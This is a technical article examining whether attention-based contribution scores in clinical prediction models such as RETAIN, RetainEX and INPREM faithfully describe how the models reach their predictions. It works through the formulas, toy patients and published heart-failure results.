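# Faithfulness of attention-based contribution scores in clinical prediction models

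## What do these models predict, and what would make an explanation of them faithful?

Clinical prediction models use a patient's health record to estimate how likely the patient is to fall ill, die or return to hospital. Many of the newer ones are neural networks, which compute this probability using too many learned numbers for anyone to usefully interpret one by one. To make the prediction easier to check, some of these networks also output a table of scores that credits part of it to each past visit and each medical code. They compute the scores from attention weights, which are numbers that set how much each visit counts in an internal sum. Medical knowledge alone cannot establish whether the scores show how the model reached its prediction, though clinicians will naturally read them that way.

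### Records and tasks

These models treat a health record as a chronological sequence of visits. The model's designers choose a fixed list of medical codes, which are standard labels for diagnoses, medications and procedures, and represent each visit as a vector with one entry per code. An entry is 1 if staff recorded the code at that visit and 0 if they did not. For example, if the list is hypertension, atrial fibrillation, diuretic and echocardiogram, a visit at which a doctor diagnosed hypertension and prescribed a diuretic is (1, 0, 1, 0). A 0 means only that nobody recorded the code, so the patient may still have the disease.

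Real lists are longer, and the vectors are almost all zeros. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) used records of 263,683 patients from Sutter Health, an American health system, with 615 groups of codes. The average visit had about three codes and the average patient had about 54 visits, so an explanation might have to rank about 165 code entries for an average patient.

Some of these models predict whether adults aged 50 to 80 will be diagnosed with heart failure. Others predict death in hospital or readmission after discharge. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) lists both among the high-stakes uses that make clinicians hesitate over opaque models. The tasks have changed little since. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) compares models that predict mortality, length of stay and diabetic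 ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), all using MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records.

### From codes to a probability

A network first replaces each code with a learned vector, called an embedding. The embedding of a visit is the sum of its codes' embeddings. If hypertension has the embedding (0.1, 0.7) and the diuretic has (0.5, 0.2), the visit above has the embedding (0.6, 0.9). Embeddings in models in use have many more coordinates, none of which needs to have a medical meaning.

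A recurrent network then processes the visits in order, keeping a vector called its state. At each visit, it computes a new state from the old one and the visit's embedding. A diagnosis of kidney disease at visit 1 alters the state, so a diuretic code at visit 2 leads to a different result than it would in a patient with healthy kidneys. This dependence on earlier visits lets such networks predict well from sequences, but it also makes it hard to determine what effect any one code had.

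Attention is a way of combining the visits with explicit weights. The network computes a raw score $e_j$ for each visit $j$ from the record itself, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give visit weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies each visit's vector by its weight and adds the results. The weights are all positive, so a visit that lowers the predicted risk can have as large a weight as one that raises it. The weights also depend on each other. Removing the third visit while keeping the other raw scores the same changes the remaining weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

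The network uses the weighted sum to compute a logit, the model's score before it is converted to a probability. For a yes-or-no outcome, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the logit. Logits of −2, 0 and 2 give probabilities of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. Contribution scores usually describe contributions to the logit, because sums are easier to split into parts than probabilities.

Researchers commonly grade the predictions with the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two patients who later developed heart failure received probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and three who did not received 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model orders five of the six possible positive-negative pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs, so it doesn't show how the model arrived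 at them.

### Faithful, plausible, accurate, causal

Clinical writers now borrow their definition of faithfulness from research on natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

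"Reasoning process" is an awkward term for a chain of matrix multiplications, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves ask what it could mean. Later definitions are easier to work with. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, refer to the model's behavior for a particular input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. Here, faithfulness means how accurately an explanation describes what the model does with its input. Anyone who has the model can investigate this by changing the record, running the model again and comparing the outputs.

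Shanklin and colleagues prove that three accepted measures of faithfulness can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful, because the measures interpret what an explanation means differently. So it makes little sense to call a score faithful without saying what the score is supposed to mean. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it will depart from the model on some input. The practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of patient.

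An invented case shows how a plausible explanation can be false of the model. Suppose a network gives a patient a logit of 1.2 for heart failure, a probability of 0.77. It puts an attention weight of 0.8 on last autumn's visit, and the screen shows that visit's main diagnosis, atrial fibrillation, as the reason. A cardiologist would find this plausible, since this heart rhythm disorder often occurs with heart failure. But suppose the network learned an embedding of all zeros for atrial fibrillation during training. The diagnosis code then adds nothing to the visit's vector and cannot affect the output. Another code from the same visit, the order for an echocardiogram, raises the logit. Deleting the diagnosis leaves the logit at 1.2, while deleting the order lowers it to −0.6, a probability of 0.35.

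The number 0.8 on that screen is correct, but the meaning attached to it there is wrong. In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) separate evidence from interpretation. Attention weights are evidence taken from the model. They become an explanation only when someone adds an interpretation of what they mean, and only that interpretation can be unfaithful.

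If the patient does develop heart failure, the prediction was right but the explanation is still false. A high AUROC over thousands of such patients would not make it true. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) warn against treating accuracy as a sign that explanations are trustworthy. They cite a comparison by Stenwig and colleagues of models that predict death in intensive care, in which the influence of individual features often disagreed with medical theory. This is good evidence that accurate models can yield implausible explanations, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, because an implausible explanation may correctly describe how the model uses its features.

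If users make better decisions with an explanation than without it, that is also weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking displays and do better at their task, even though every display misdescribed the model.

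Causal claims about the patient need more evidence than a faithful explanation of the model can provide. In the invented case, a faithful explanation would highlight the echocardiogram order. Doctors order that scan when they already suspect a weak heart, so the code predicts the disease well. Cancelling the scan would lower the model's output but would not change the heart. Wang and colleagues make the same point about blood pressure before anesthesia, which may be the strongest predictor of a dangerous fall in pressure afterwards. Raising it artificially would not necessarily reduce the risk in proportion. Deleting a code and running the model again only tests how the model responds, so learning what a treatment does requires studying patients.

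### Three meanings of "contribution"

Jin and colleagues define attribution as assigning each input feature a number for its contribution to one chosen output. "Contribution" has at least three meanings, so even a reader who wants only an accurate account of the model has to choose one.

A contribution score can mean a share of the logit. The scores must then add up to the logit, apart from a constant or a reference value, a property called completeness. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that every such division needs an answer to "compared to what?". If the reference is a record with no codes, the scores divide the difference between the patient's logit and the logit for that empty record.

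A code's contribution can also mean what would change if the code were absent. The deletion effect is the logit with the code present minus the logit after removing the code and rerunning the model. The difficulty is defining absence. One can set the entry to zero and leave everything else unchanged, or fill it with values from other patients and average the model's outputs. Those values can come from patients in general or only from patients whose other codes are the same. Sarpong and Commey note that these two averages agree only when the features are independent of each other. Medical codes are not independent. For example, a record with insulin but no diabetes diagnosis is unusual, and the model may have seen few like it.

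The remaining meaning is the output's response to a very small change in the input, which is the gradient, or slope. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) separates methods that describe this response from methods that describe a feature's effect against a baseline. The two can disagree completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the input raised the output from 0 to 1. Gradients are also odd for codes because a patient cannot have 0.99 of a diagnosis, so the small change produces a record that could not exist.

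In a toy model, two codes stand for the same disease, and the logit is $4s - s^2$, where $s$ is the sum of their two entries. The logit is 0 with neither code, 3 with one and 4 with both, so the second code adds less than the first.

- Dividing the logit evenly gives each code a share of 2.
- Deleting either code lowers the logit from 4 to 3, a deletion effect of 1.
- The slope is $4 - 2s$, which at $s = 2$ is 0.

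All of these are correct, but it is a mistake to compute the share of 2 and tell a clinician that the logit would fall by 2 without the code. This mistake is easy to make. Choi and colleagues' attention model, RETAIN, computes shares of the logit, yet they introduce its score by asking which change to the input would move the prediction most while the attention weights stay fixed.

### Attention weights read as importance

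An attention weight alone is none of these quantities, because it has no sign, gives no information about individual codes, and leaves out everything the network does after the weighted sum. Clinical papers still interpret it as importance, sometimes a few lines after warning against doing so.

In a review published in August 2026, Wang and colleagues write that "Attention weights are not feature importance scores" and call the confusion common in clinical work. If an anesthesiologist sees a high weight on one moment of a brain-wave recording and concludes that this moment caused the predicted depth of anesthesia, the mathematics does not support that inference. Yet in the next paragraph they credit attention with "genuine interpretability". One of their examples is a model that predicts depth of anesthesia from the history of drug infusions. They say its weights identify the time steps that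 most influenced the estimate. For another model, they cite the weights' agreement with known neurophysiology, which is an argument for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Other papers also treat attention as a measure of importance. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, acknowledge that the reliability of attention weights as explanations is debated, but then describe attention as highlighting the scans and chemotherapy cycles "driving a prediction" and recommend models like RETAIN "with clear attention maps". *Enhanced language models for predicting and understanding HIV care disengagement*, a study of patients in Tanzania, includes relative importance for the output in its definition of an attention score. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* is a stricter review,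 which holds that attention weights do not reliably explain a decision and lists the lack of faithfulness testing as a gap. Rizzo and colleagues go further and call the reading of attention as importance plausible but disproved. Jacovi and Goldberg had said only that recent work cast doubt on it. Their milder wording seems safer, since a weight may track importance in one model but not in another.

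Faithfulness matters most when a clinician uses the explanation to audit the model, checking whether its prediction rests on medically relevant grounds. Shanklin and colleagues treat this as a standard case where faithfulness is necessary, because a false explanation can lead the clinician to rely on the model for the wrong reasons. In the invented example, the cardiologist sees atrial fibrillation, approves, and never learns that the model depends on an echocardiogram order. If the hospital bought the model to find patients whom nobody yet suspects of having heart failure, the model will miss many of them because nobody has ordered their scan. An explanation that looked medically implausible would at least have prompted questions. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending, suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

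A cardiologist cannot detect an unfaithful explanation just by examining it more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that when designers call a model interpretable by construction, that claim needs to be tested like any other.

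## How does RETAIN compute a contribution for each visit and code?

Choi and colleagues designed RETAIN to predict about as well as a recurrent network while keeping the last part of the calculation simple enough to split into one term per code. The name is short for "reverse time attention" and refers to the order in which the model processes a record, from the latest visit back to the first. Two later clinical models, RetainEX and INPREM, adapt its score, and researchers still used RETAIN as a baseline in 2026.

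### Five steps from record to probability

RETAIN can make a new prediction after every visit, but for heart failure it makes a single prediction after the last visit. Suppose a patient has $T$ visits, and let $x_{j,k}$ be 1 if visit $j$ contains code $k$ and 0 otherwise.

Step 1 adds up the embeddings of each visit's codes. They are the columns of a matrix $W_{emb}$, so the sum is a matrix product:

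$$\mathbf{v}_j = W_{emb}\,\mathbf{x}_j$$

Step 2 produces the visit weights. A recurrent network processes the embeddings in the order $\mathbf{v}_T, \dots, \mathbf{v}_1$ and has a state $\mathbf{g}_j$ when it reaches visit $j$. The model computes a raw score from each state and applies softmax:

$$e_j = \mathbf{w}_\alpha^\top \mathbf{g}_j + b_\alpha, \qquad (\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_T) = \text{softmax}(e_1,\dots,e_T)$$

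Step 3 produces the coordinate weights. A second recurrent network processes the same reversed sequence and has its own states $\mathbf{h}_j$:

$$\boldsymbol\beta_j = \tanh(W_\beta \mathbf{h}_j + \mathbf{b}_\beta)$$

The tanh function maps every number to a value between −1 and 1, so a coordinate weight can shrink a coordinate of the embedding, set it to zero or reverse its sign.

Step 4 combines the visits into one vector. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, so that $(0.5, -1) \odot (4, 2) = (2, -2)$:

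$$\mathbf{c} = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_j\,(\boldsymbol\beta_j \odot \mathbf{v}_j)$$

Step 5 computes the logit $z = W\mathbf{c} + b$ and converts it to a probability. Training fits all the matrices and both recurrent networks together. In the heart failure model, the embeddings and the states of both networks each had 128 coordinates.

The vector $\boldsymbol\beta$, which Choi and colleagues call "variable-level attention", has one weight for each coordinate of the embedding, not one for each code. All the codes in a visit share these weights, so two codes from the same visit get different scores only because their embeddings differ. Visit weights are always positive, so if a code raises the logit in one patient and lowers it in another, the change in sign must come from $\boldsymbol\beta$, whose entries can be negative.

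Because the order is reversed, a recurrent network that reaches visit $j$ has processed only that visit and later ones. The raw score of the last visit therefore depends on that visit alone, while the raw score of the first depends on the whole record. Softmax then makes every visit weight depend on every visit. Choi and colleagues say they chose reverse order partly because doctors work back through a record from the present. They also argue that in forward order, the first visit would get the same raw score at every prediction, and the raw scores would have to keep growing for recent visits to get more weight, which is unstable over long records.

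A peer reviewer of Choi and colleagues' paper doubted that recent events deserve more attention, because the risk of diabetic complications depends on how long ago the diabetes began. This is a fair objection to the motivation for RETAIN, but the formulas do not force the model to favor recent visits. If an old visit is informative, training can give it the largest weight.

### Why the recurrent networks only set the weights

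Attention models for text usually do the reverse, encoding the words with a recurrent network and computing the attention weights with a simpler one. In a clinical version of that design, each visit would be represented by a recurrent state that mixes its codes with codes from other visits. If a patient had kidney disease recorded at visit 1 and a diuretic at visit 2, the state for visit 2 would combine both codes, and its attention weight would not show how much each contributed to the prediction.

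In RETAIN, the vector for visit 2 is the sum of the embeddings of its own codes, and the recurrent networks supply only multipliers. The two codes can still interact through these multipliers. Because the networks read the visits in reverse order, the diuretic in visit 2 can change the coordinate weights of visit 1, but the kidney disease in visit 1 can affect visit 2 only by changing how softmax divides the visit weights.

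An optional extension that uses the dates of visits follows the same principle. Choi and colleagues feed the time of each visit to the two recurrent networks but leave it out of the vectors that step 4 adds up. Adding the times raised the AUROC for heart failure prediction by 0.003, and the sum remained as easy to split into contributions as before.

The RETAIN paper also suggests replacing the linear embedding in step 1 with a small neural network, which it describes as still interpretable. This would reduce interpretability more than the paper acknowledges. The logit would still split into one term per visit, but a visit's embedding would no longer be the sum of its codes' embeddings, so there would be no exact way to divide the visit's term among its codes.

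### Splitting the logit

The derivation takes two substitutions. Putting step 4 into step 5 gives one term per visit:

$$z = b + \sum_j \alpha_j\,W(\boldsymbol\beta_j \odot \mathbf{v}_j)$$

By step 1, $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the sum over codes of $x_{j,k}\,W_{emb}[:,k]$, where $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is column $k$ of the matrix, the embedding of code $k$. Multiplying a sum by $\boldsymbol\beta_j$, by $W$ or by $\alpha_j$ gives the same result as multiplying each of its parts and then adding, so the sum over codes can move to the front:

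$$z = b + \sum_j \sum_k \omega_{j,k}, \qquad \omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\,W\big(\boldsymbol\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\,x_{j,k}$$

The contribution score $\omega_{j,k}$ is the part of the logit that the formula assigns to code $k$ at visit $j$. The scores and the bias $b$ add up exactly to the logit, so the scores have the completeness property. If the model predicts several outcomes, $W$ has one row for each, and every code at every visit gets one score per outcome.

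The reference for these scores is the empty record. Its embeddings are all zero, so its logit is $b$, whatever the weights are.

A code the patient doesn't have always scores 0, because its $x_{j,k}$ is 0. If the model gives a low risk to someone with no history of heart disease, the table shows no contribution from the missing diagnoses. Choi and colleagues point out that for inputs that are not just 0 or 1, such as laboratory values, the contribution is the coefficient of $x_{j,k}$ multiplied by the measured value.

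Choi and colleagues interpret the score under the fixed-weight assumption, which holds the weights $\alpha$ and $\boldsymbol\beta$ constant. In the model, these weights depend on the codes.

### A toy patient

We can work through the whole calculation by hand for a patient with two visits. Visit 1 contains only code A, with the embedding (8, 0). Visit 2 contains only code C, with the embedding (0, 1). Let $W = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, and let every coordinate weight be 0.5. Instead of computing each visit's raw score with the first recurrent network, let the score be $\ln 3$ times the second coordinate of the visit's embedding.

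| | Visit 1 (code A) | Visit 2 (code C) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (8, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Raw score $e_j$ | 0 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| Visit weight $\alpha_j$ | 1/(1+3) = 0.25 | 3/(1+3) = 0.75 |
| $\boldsymbol\beta_j \odot$ embedding | (4, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Contribution score $\omega$ | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 0.75 × 0 = 0 |

The weighted sum is (1, 0.375). Since $W$ uses only the first coordinate, the logit is 1 and the probability is 0.73. The scores add up to the logit by construction.

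Visit 2 has three times the weight of visit 1, yet its contribution score is 0 because its embedding lies entirely in the second coordinate, which the output ignores. Choi and colleagues write that the largest visit weights identify the visits that contribute to the prediction, and that $\alpha$ alone shows which visit is influential but not why. For the toy patient, $\alpha$ does not even identify which visit contributes, at least if "contribute" means what their formula measures. A display that shaded visits by $\alpha$ would direct a doctor to the wrong visit.

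A reviewer of Choi and colleagues' paper noticed another weakness of visit weights. Multiplying $\alpha$ by a constant and dividing $\boldsymbol\beta$ by the same constant leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The constant has to differ between visits because the visit weights must sum to 1. In the toy patient, setting both visit weights to 0.5 and the coordinate weights to 0.25 at visit 1 and 0.75 at visit 2 leaves the products $\alpha_j\boldsymbol\beta_j$ unchanged, so the scores, the logit and the probability also stay the same. But the two visits now seem equally important. The contribution score avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on the product.

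Anyone who computes these scores from existing software should also check which weight belongs to which visit. The version of RETAIN in PyHealth, an open-source library of clinical prediction models, reverses the visits, computes both sets of weights, and then multiplies them by the visits in their original order without reversing the weights back. It therefore applies the weights computed at the last visit to the first. In the toy patient, code A would get the visit weight of 0.75, and the logit would be 3 instead of 1. A network trained this way may still predict well, since training adjusts the rest of the network to fit. But it differs from the published model, and putting its weights into the published formula visit by visit would give scores that do not add up to its logit. PyHealth also runs a separate RETAIN layer for each type of input, such as diagnoses and procedures, so one visit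 can have several visit weights.

### Accuracy on heart failure and other tasks

For their main experiment, Choi and colleagues selected 3,884 Sutter Health patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 controls who did not. *Using recurrent neural network models for early detection of heart failure onset*, an earlier paper by Choi, Schuetz and colleagues, reports the same counts for data from between May 2000 and May 2013. The researchers matched controls to cases by sex, age and location and gave each control the diagnosis date of the matching case. The models received the codes from the 18 months before that date. The researchers used 75% of the patients for training, 10% for tuning and 15% for the final test.

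| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on counts of codes | 0.7900 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer, on the same counts | 0.8256 |
| Plain recurrent network, two layers | 0.8706 |
| Recurrent network with visit weights from a simple network | 0.8624 |
| Recurrent network with visit weights from a reverse-order recurrent network | 0.8717 |
| RETAIN | 0.8705 |

The AUROCs of the last four models span only 0.009, and their standard deviations are about 0.008, so this test cannot rank them. It does support the main claim about accuracy, because using recurrence only to compute the attention weights did not measurably reduce accuracy on these patients.

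The gap of 0.08 over logistic regression is harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues attribute it to the order of events, which code counts leave out. But adding a hidden layer to the regression, with the same counts as input, closes over 40% of the gap without any information about order. A reviewer of the paper also called the comparison unfair, because there are standard ways to give a logistic regression information about time. The same reviewer objected to the 18-month window. A doctor seeing a new patient doesn't know when, or whether, a diagnosis will come, so nobody could prepare the input this way at an ordinary visit. The AUROC measures how well the models separate the two groups just before the date of diagnosis, which is probably an easier task than the one a clinic would need them to do.

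Choi and colleagues also had the models predict the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. RETAIN's top ten predictions included 67.7% of the actual diagnoses, compared with 69.1% for the plain recurrent network and 55.8% for logistic regression. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the plain network did slightly better than RETAIN on this task.

Later results for RETAIN on heart failure vary widely. *Neural-signature methods for structured EHR prediction* lists an AUROC of 0.769 from American records with only diagnosis codes as input, 0.822 from a much larger group with medications, surgery and demographics added, and 0.951 from British records that included primary care. The patients and inputs differ so much that one can infer little about the model itself from these figures.

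RETAIN did less well in a recent comparison by Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*. The task was to predict which patients with controlled asthma would lose control of it. RETAIN reached an AUROC of 0.593, logistic regression 0.594, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, 0.647. Their own model, a transformer (a network that uses attention throughout), reached 0.682. They had pretrained it on about half of a collection of 75 million patients, so its lead over RETAIN isn't surprising. RETAIN's tie with logistic regression matters more, because predicting better than simple models was the reason to accept its complexity. Du and colleagues also trained RETAIN to predict the results of blood tests for anemia and found that none of its top features had a clear link to anemia. This makes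 the list implausible, but it may still be faithful, since RETAIN had an AUROC of 0.80 on the task and so was using something informative.

### The patient in the figure

Choi and colleagues support their claim that RETAIN is interpretable with a figure about one patient. They picked a test-set patient who developed heart failure, without explaining their choice, and plotted the contribution score of every code at every visit. The patient had a long series of skin problems, including the removal of a lesion. Later visits, before the heart failure diagnosis, contained codes for an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. The skin codes from early visits had scores near zero, and the heart codes from recent visits had large positive scores. RETAIN gave this patient a risk of 24.7%, about twice the share of cases in the study group (11.8%).

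This picture would make sense to a cardiologist, but a reviewer of Choi and colleagues' paper asked why the skin codes became more negative in the more recent visits. Larger visit weights on those visits may explain it. A code has the same embedding at every visit, so only the weights can change its score, and a larger visit weight magnifies a small negative score just as it magnifies a positive one. The skin codes may therefore have become more negative without any change in the patient's skin. The plotted scores can't confirm this, because they combine $\alpha$ and $\boldsymbol\beta$ into one number.

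Choi and colleagues then reversed the order of the visits and ran the model again. The heart codes now came first and the skin codes last. The heart codes still had positive scores, but smaller ones, and the risk fell to 9.0%. A logistic regression on counts would give both records the same risk, so this run does show that RETAIN's prediction depends on the order of events, at least for this patient. (A third version of the figure adds two heart medications to the record.)

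The reversed record is much weaker evidence that the scores are faithful. When the risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%, the logit fell by 1.2, from −1.11 to −2.31. The scores and the bias always add up to the logit, and the bias is the same in both runs, so the total of the scores had to fall by 1.2 as well. This would have happened even if the individual scores were badly misleading.

In 2016, one reviewer complained that Choi and colleagues' evaluation of interpretability "contains only anecdotes", and another that it involved only one person and no comparison with the coefficients of a logistic regression. Choi and colleagues also tested RETAIN on a second dataset, MIMIC-III, which is an earlier version of the MIMIC-IV hospital database. On the page where they published their code, they report that RETAIN predicts death in this dataset with an AUROC above 0.8, "but the interpretations are not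 super clear". They blame the data, because only 7,500 of the patients had more than one hospital visit and most of those had just two.

The RETAIN paper reports no test of faithfulness. Choi and colleagues reordered one patient's visits and added medications to the record, but they did not compare a code's score with the change in the logit after deleting that code and rerunning the model.

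## How do other clinical models compute such scores, and what do they assume?

RETAIN's logit splits exactly into one term per code because its recurrent networks only set the weights. Some later models keep this arrangement, while others apply attention to vectors in which a network has already combined information from the visits, or directly to a list of patient features. All of them produce numbers that could be displayed as "contributions", but only RETAIN's arrangement divides the logit exactly among the codes.

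### RetainEX: two embeddings for each code

In *RetainVis*, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018) built a visual tool for exploring health records around a modified RETAIN called RetainEX. They trained RetainEX on a sample of South Korea's national health insurance records, with 1,400 codes for treatments, diagnoses and prescriptions. The model used a patient's visits in the first half of a year to predict whether a first diagnosis of heart failure would follow or, in a separate task, a first diagnosis of cataract.

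RetainEX gives each code two embeddings. One goes into the recurrent networks that compute the weights $\alpha$ and $\boldsymbol\beta$, and the other goes into the weighted sum. If $W^b_{emb}$ holds the second set of embeddings and $\mathbf{w}$ the output weights, a code $k$ present at visit $j$ has the score

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\,\mathbf{w}^\top\big(\boldsymbol\beta_j \odot W^b_{emb}[:,k]\big)$$

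This formula is the same as RETAIN's except for the second matrix. In both models, $\boldsymbol\beta$ weights the coordinates of the embedding, not the codes. Kwon and colleagues nevertheless describe $\boldsymbol\beta$ as the importance of each code within a visit, and Jin and colleagues likewise describe RETAIN as attending to individual features.

Kwon and colleagues included the second embedding so that users could mark scores that looked too low or too high and have the tool correct them. The tool retrains only $W^b_{emb}$, which changes the marked scores but not the attention weights. The fixed-weight assumption therefore holds exactly for this kind of edit, but it fails when a user removes a code from the record, because the code then also disappears from the input to the recurrent networks.

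The networks in RetainEX process the visits in both directions, so the coordinate weights of every visit depend on the whole record. In RETAIN, the coordinate weights of the last visit depend on that visit alone. The RetainEX networks also receive the time since the previous visit, $\Delta t$, in three forms: $\Delta t$, $1/\Delta t$ and $1/\log(e+\Delta t)$. A gap of one day gives 1, 1 and 0.76, and a gap of 100 days gives 100, 0.01 and 0.22. The gaps have no scores of their own, so if a user moves two visits closer together and the risk rises, the rise appears in the scores of the codes, although no code has changed.

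RetainEX also differs from RETAIN in its reference point. As published, it adds no constant to the sum of the scores, so an empty record has a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5. But Kwon and colleagues trained it on ten controls for every case, so for a patient whose predicted risk equals the share of cases, 1 in 11, the scores have to add up to −2.3. RETAIN can account for a low base rate in its bias term, whereas RetainEX has to account for it in the scores of the codes. A negative score may therefore reflect only the rarity of the disease in the study group.

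Kwon and colleagues compute a visit's score by adding up the scores of its codes. This sum is a better summary than the visit weight because it has a sign and is a true share of the logit, but positive and negative code scores can cancel out. Their tool colors each visit from blue (negative) through white to red (positive), so a visit with a diagnosis at +1.5 and a drug at −1.5 would appear white, just like a visit whose codes all score zero.

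RetainEX predicted heart failure with an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.905 for RETAIN on the same patients. Without the time values, RetainEX reached 0.946. Kwon and colleagues credit this version's improvement over RETAIN to the second embedding, but it also processed the visits in both directions, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The tool lets users delete a code and rerun the model, so they could measure how each deletion changes the prediction. In the body of the paper, however, Kwon and colleagues checked the scores against medical knowledge. They found high scores for hypertension, ischemic heart disease and heart drugs such as bisoprolol, which supports the scores' plausibility.

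Their worked example is hard to interpret because it changes the patient's record and the model at once. A fictional analyst finds a patient who developed heart failure despite a predicted risk of 0.076. She deletes codes for injuries and painkillers, moves some visits closer together, and asks the tool to raise the scores of hypertension, ischemic heart disease, aspirin and a bilirubin code. The risk rises to 0.600, with hypertension as the top contributor. The rise can't be attributed to any one of her edits, and hypertension's high rank is unsurprising because she asked for a higher score. The new scores still add up to the new model's logit, but their medical plausibility now comes partly from her edits.

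### INPREM's contribution matrix

*INPREM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2020) presents a model for healthcare prediction that outputs its scores as a contribution matrix. Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Modeling of Hospital Readmission*, give the formula, which in the notation used for RETAIN is

$$CM[j,k] = W^\top\big(\alpha_j\,\boldsymbol\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)$$

Here $W$ has one column for each predicted class, so each cell $CM[j,k]$ contains one number per class. For a patient with 54 visits, a list of 615 codes and two classes, the matrix has 66,420 numbers. The formula Wang and Zhu print lacks RETAIN's final factor $x_{j,k}$, so it gives a number even for a code the patient never had. Only the cells for codes present at the visit are shares of the logit.

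Scores from a single class layer can also be misleading. Suppose a model computes one logit for "heart failure" and one for "no heart failure" and turns the pair into probabilities with softmax. The predicted risk then depends only on the difference between the two logits. A code that contributes +1 to the heart failure logit and +2 to the other lowers the predicted risk, but a display of the heart failure layer alone would show it as a risk factor because its contribution there is positive.

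Zhang and colleagues call INPREM a linear model that encodes non-linear relationships in its weights. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020), which applies RETAIN to forecasting glucose in people with diabetes, says that RETAIN's last step is linear but the model is still non-linear because recurrent networks compute its weights. The second description is safer, because the coefficients in a linear model such as logistic regression are the same for every patient, whereas the weights in RETAIN and INPREM change with the record. Requiring the form "a weight times the input" restricts a model very little when the weight may depend on the input. Even $x^2$ has that form, with $x$ as the weight. The linear last step does guarantee that the scores add up.

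INPREM also estimates the uncertainty in its predictions. Zhang and colleagues place a random gate on each weight of the network, which switches the weight on or off. Running the same record many times with different gate settings gives a spread of predictions, and a wide spread indicates high model uncertainty. A separate branch of the network estimates noise in the data.

Sampling complicates the matrix because each run has its own attention weights and therefore its own scores. The averaged scores add up to the average logit, apart from any constant, but the average logit does not correspond to the average probability. If two runs give logits of 0 and 4, the average logit is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, while the two probabilities (0.50 and 0.98) average 0.74. A screen that showed the average matrix with the average probability would therefore show scores that correspond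 to a slightly different probability from the one displayed. Sampling could also show how much each cell varies between runs, which would help a doctor decide whether to take a score of 0.3 seriously.

The abstract of *INPREM* reports that the model is significantly more accurate than existing approaches. It also offers a case study of how physicians might use the matrix's scores and the uncertainty in a decision. Like RETAIN's single-patient example, this case study can't establish that the scores are faithful.

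### Attention over states that already mix visits

Dipole, a 2017 model for predicting diagnoses, runs a recurrent network over the visits in both directions and then applies attention to the network's states. Kwon and colleagues did not base their tool on it because it explains predictions only at the visit level. A more basic problem, which RETAIN's design avoids, is that each state combines information from its own visit with information from other visits.

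Two visits are enough to show this. Let the first state equal the first visit's embedding, $\mathbf{h}_1 = \mathbf{v}_1$, and let the network build the second state mostly from the first:

$$\mathbf{h}_2 = 0.8\,\mathbf{h}_1 + 0.2\,\mathbf{v}_2$$

Attention then gives weight 0.1 to the first state and 0.9 to the second. The weighted sum is

$$0.1\,\mathbf{h}_1 + 0.9\,\mathbf{h}_2 = 0.82\,\mathbf{v}_1 + 0.18\,\mathbf{v}_2$$

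A display of the attention weights would show 90% on the second visit, but 82% of the vector that reaches the output comes from the first. If the first visit recorded kidney disease and the second a routine eye test, a doctor using the display would focus on the eye test.

We can recover the right percentages in this example because the mixing is linear and known. But a trained recurrent network mixes the visits non-linearly. Its logit may still split exactly into one signed term per state, $\alpha_j W\mathbf{h}_j$, but there is no exact way to divide these terms among visits or codes.

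The weights could still be roughly right in a particular model if the network learns to discard old information quickly, so that each state mainly reflects its own visit. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, so someone has to check it by measuring the trained network.

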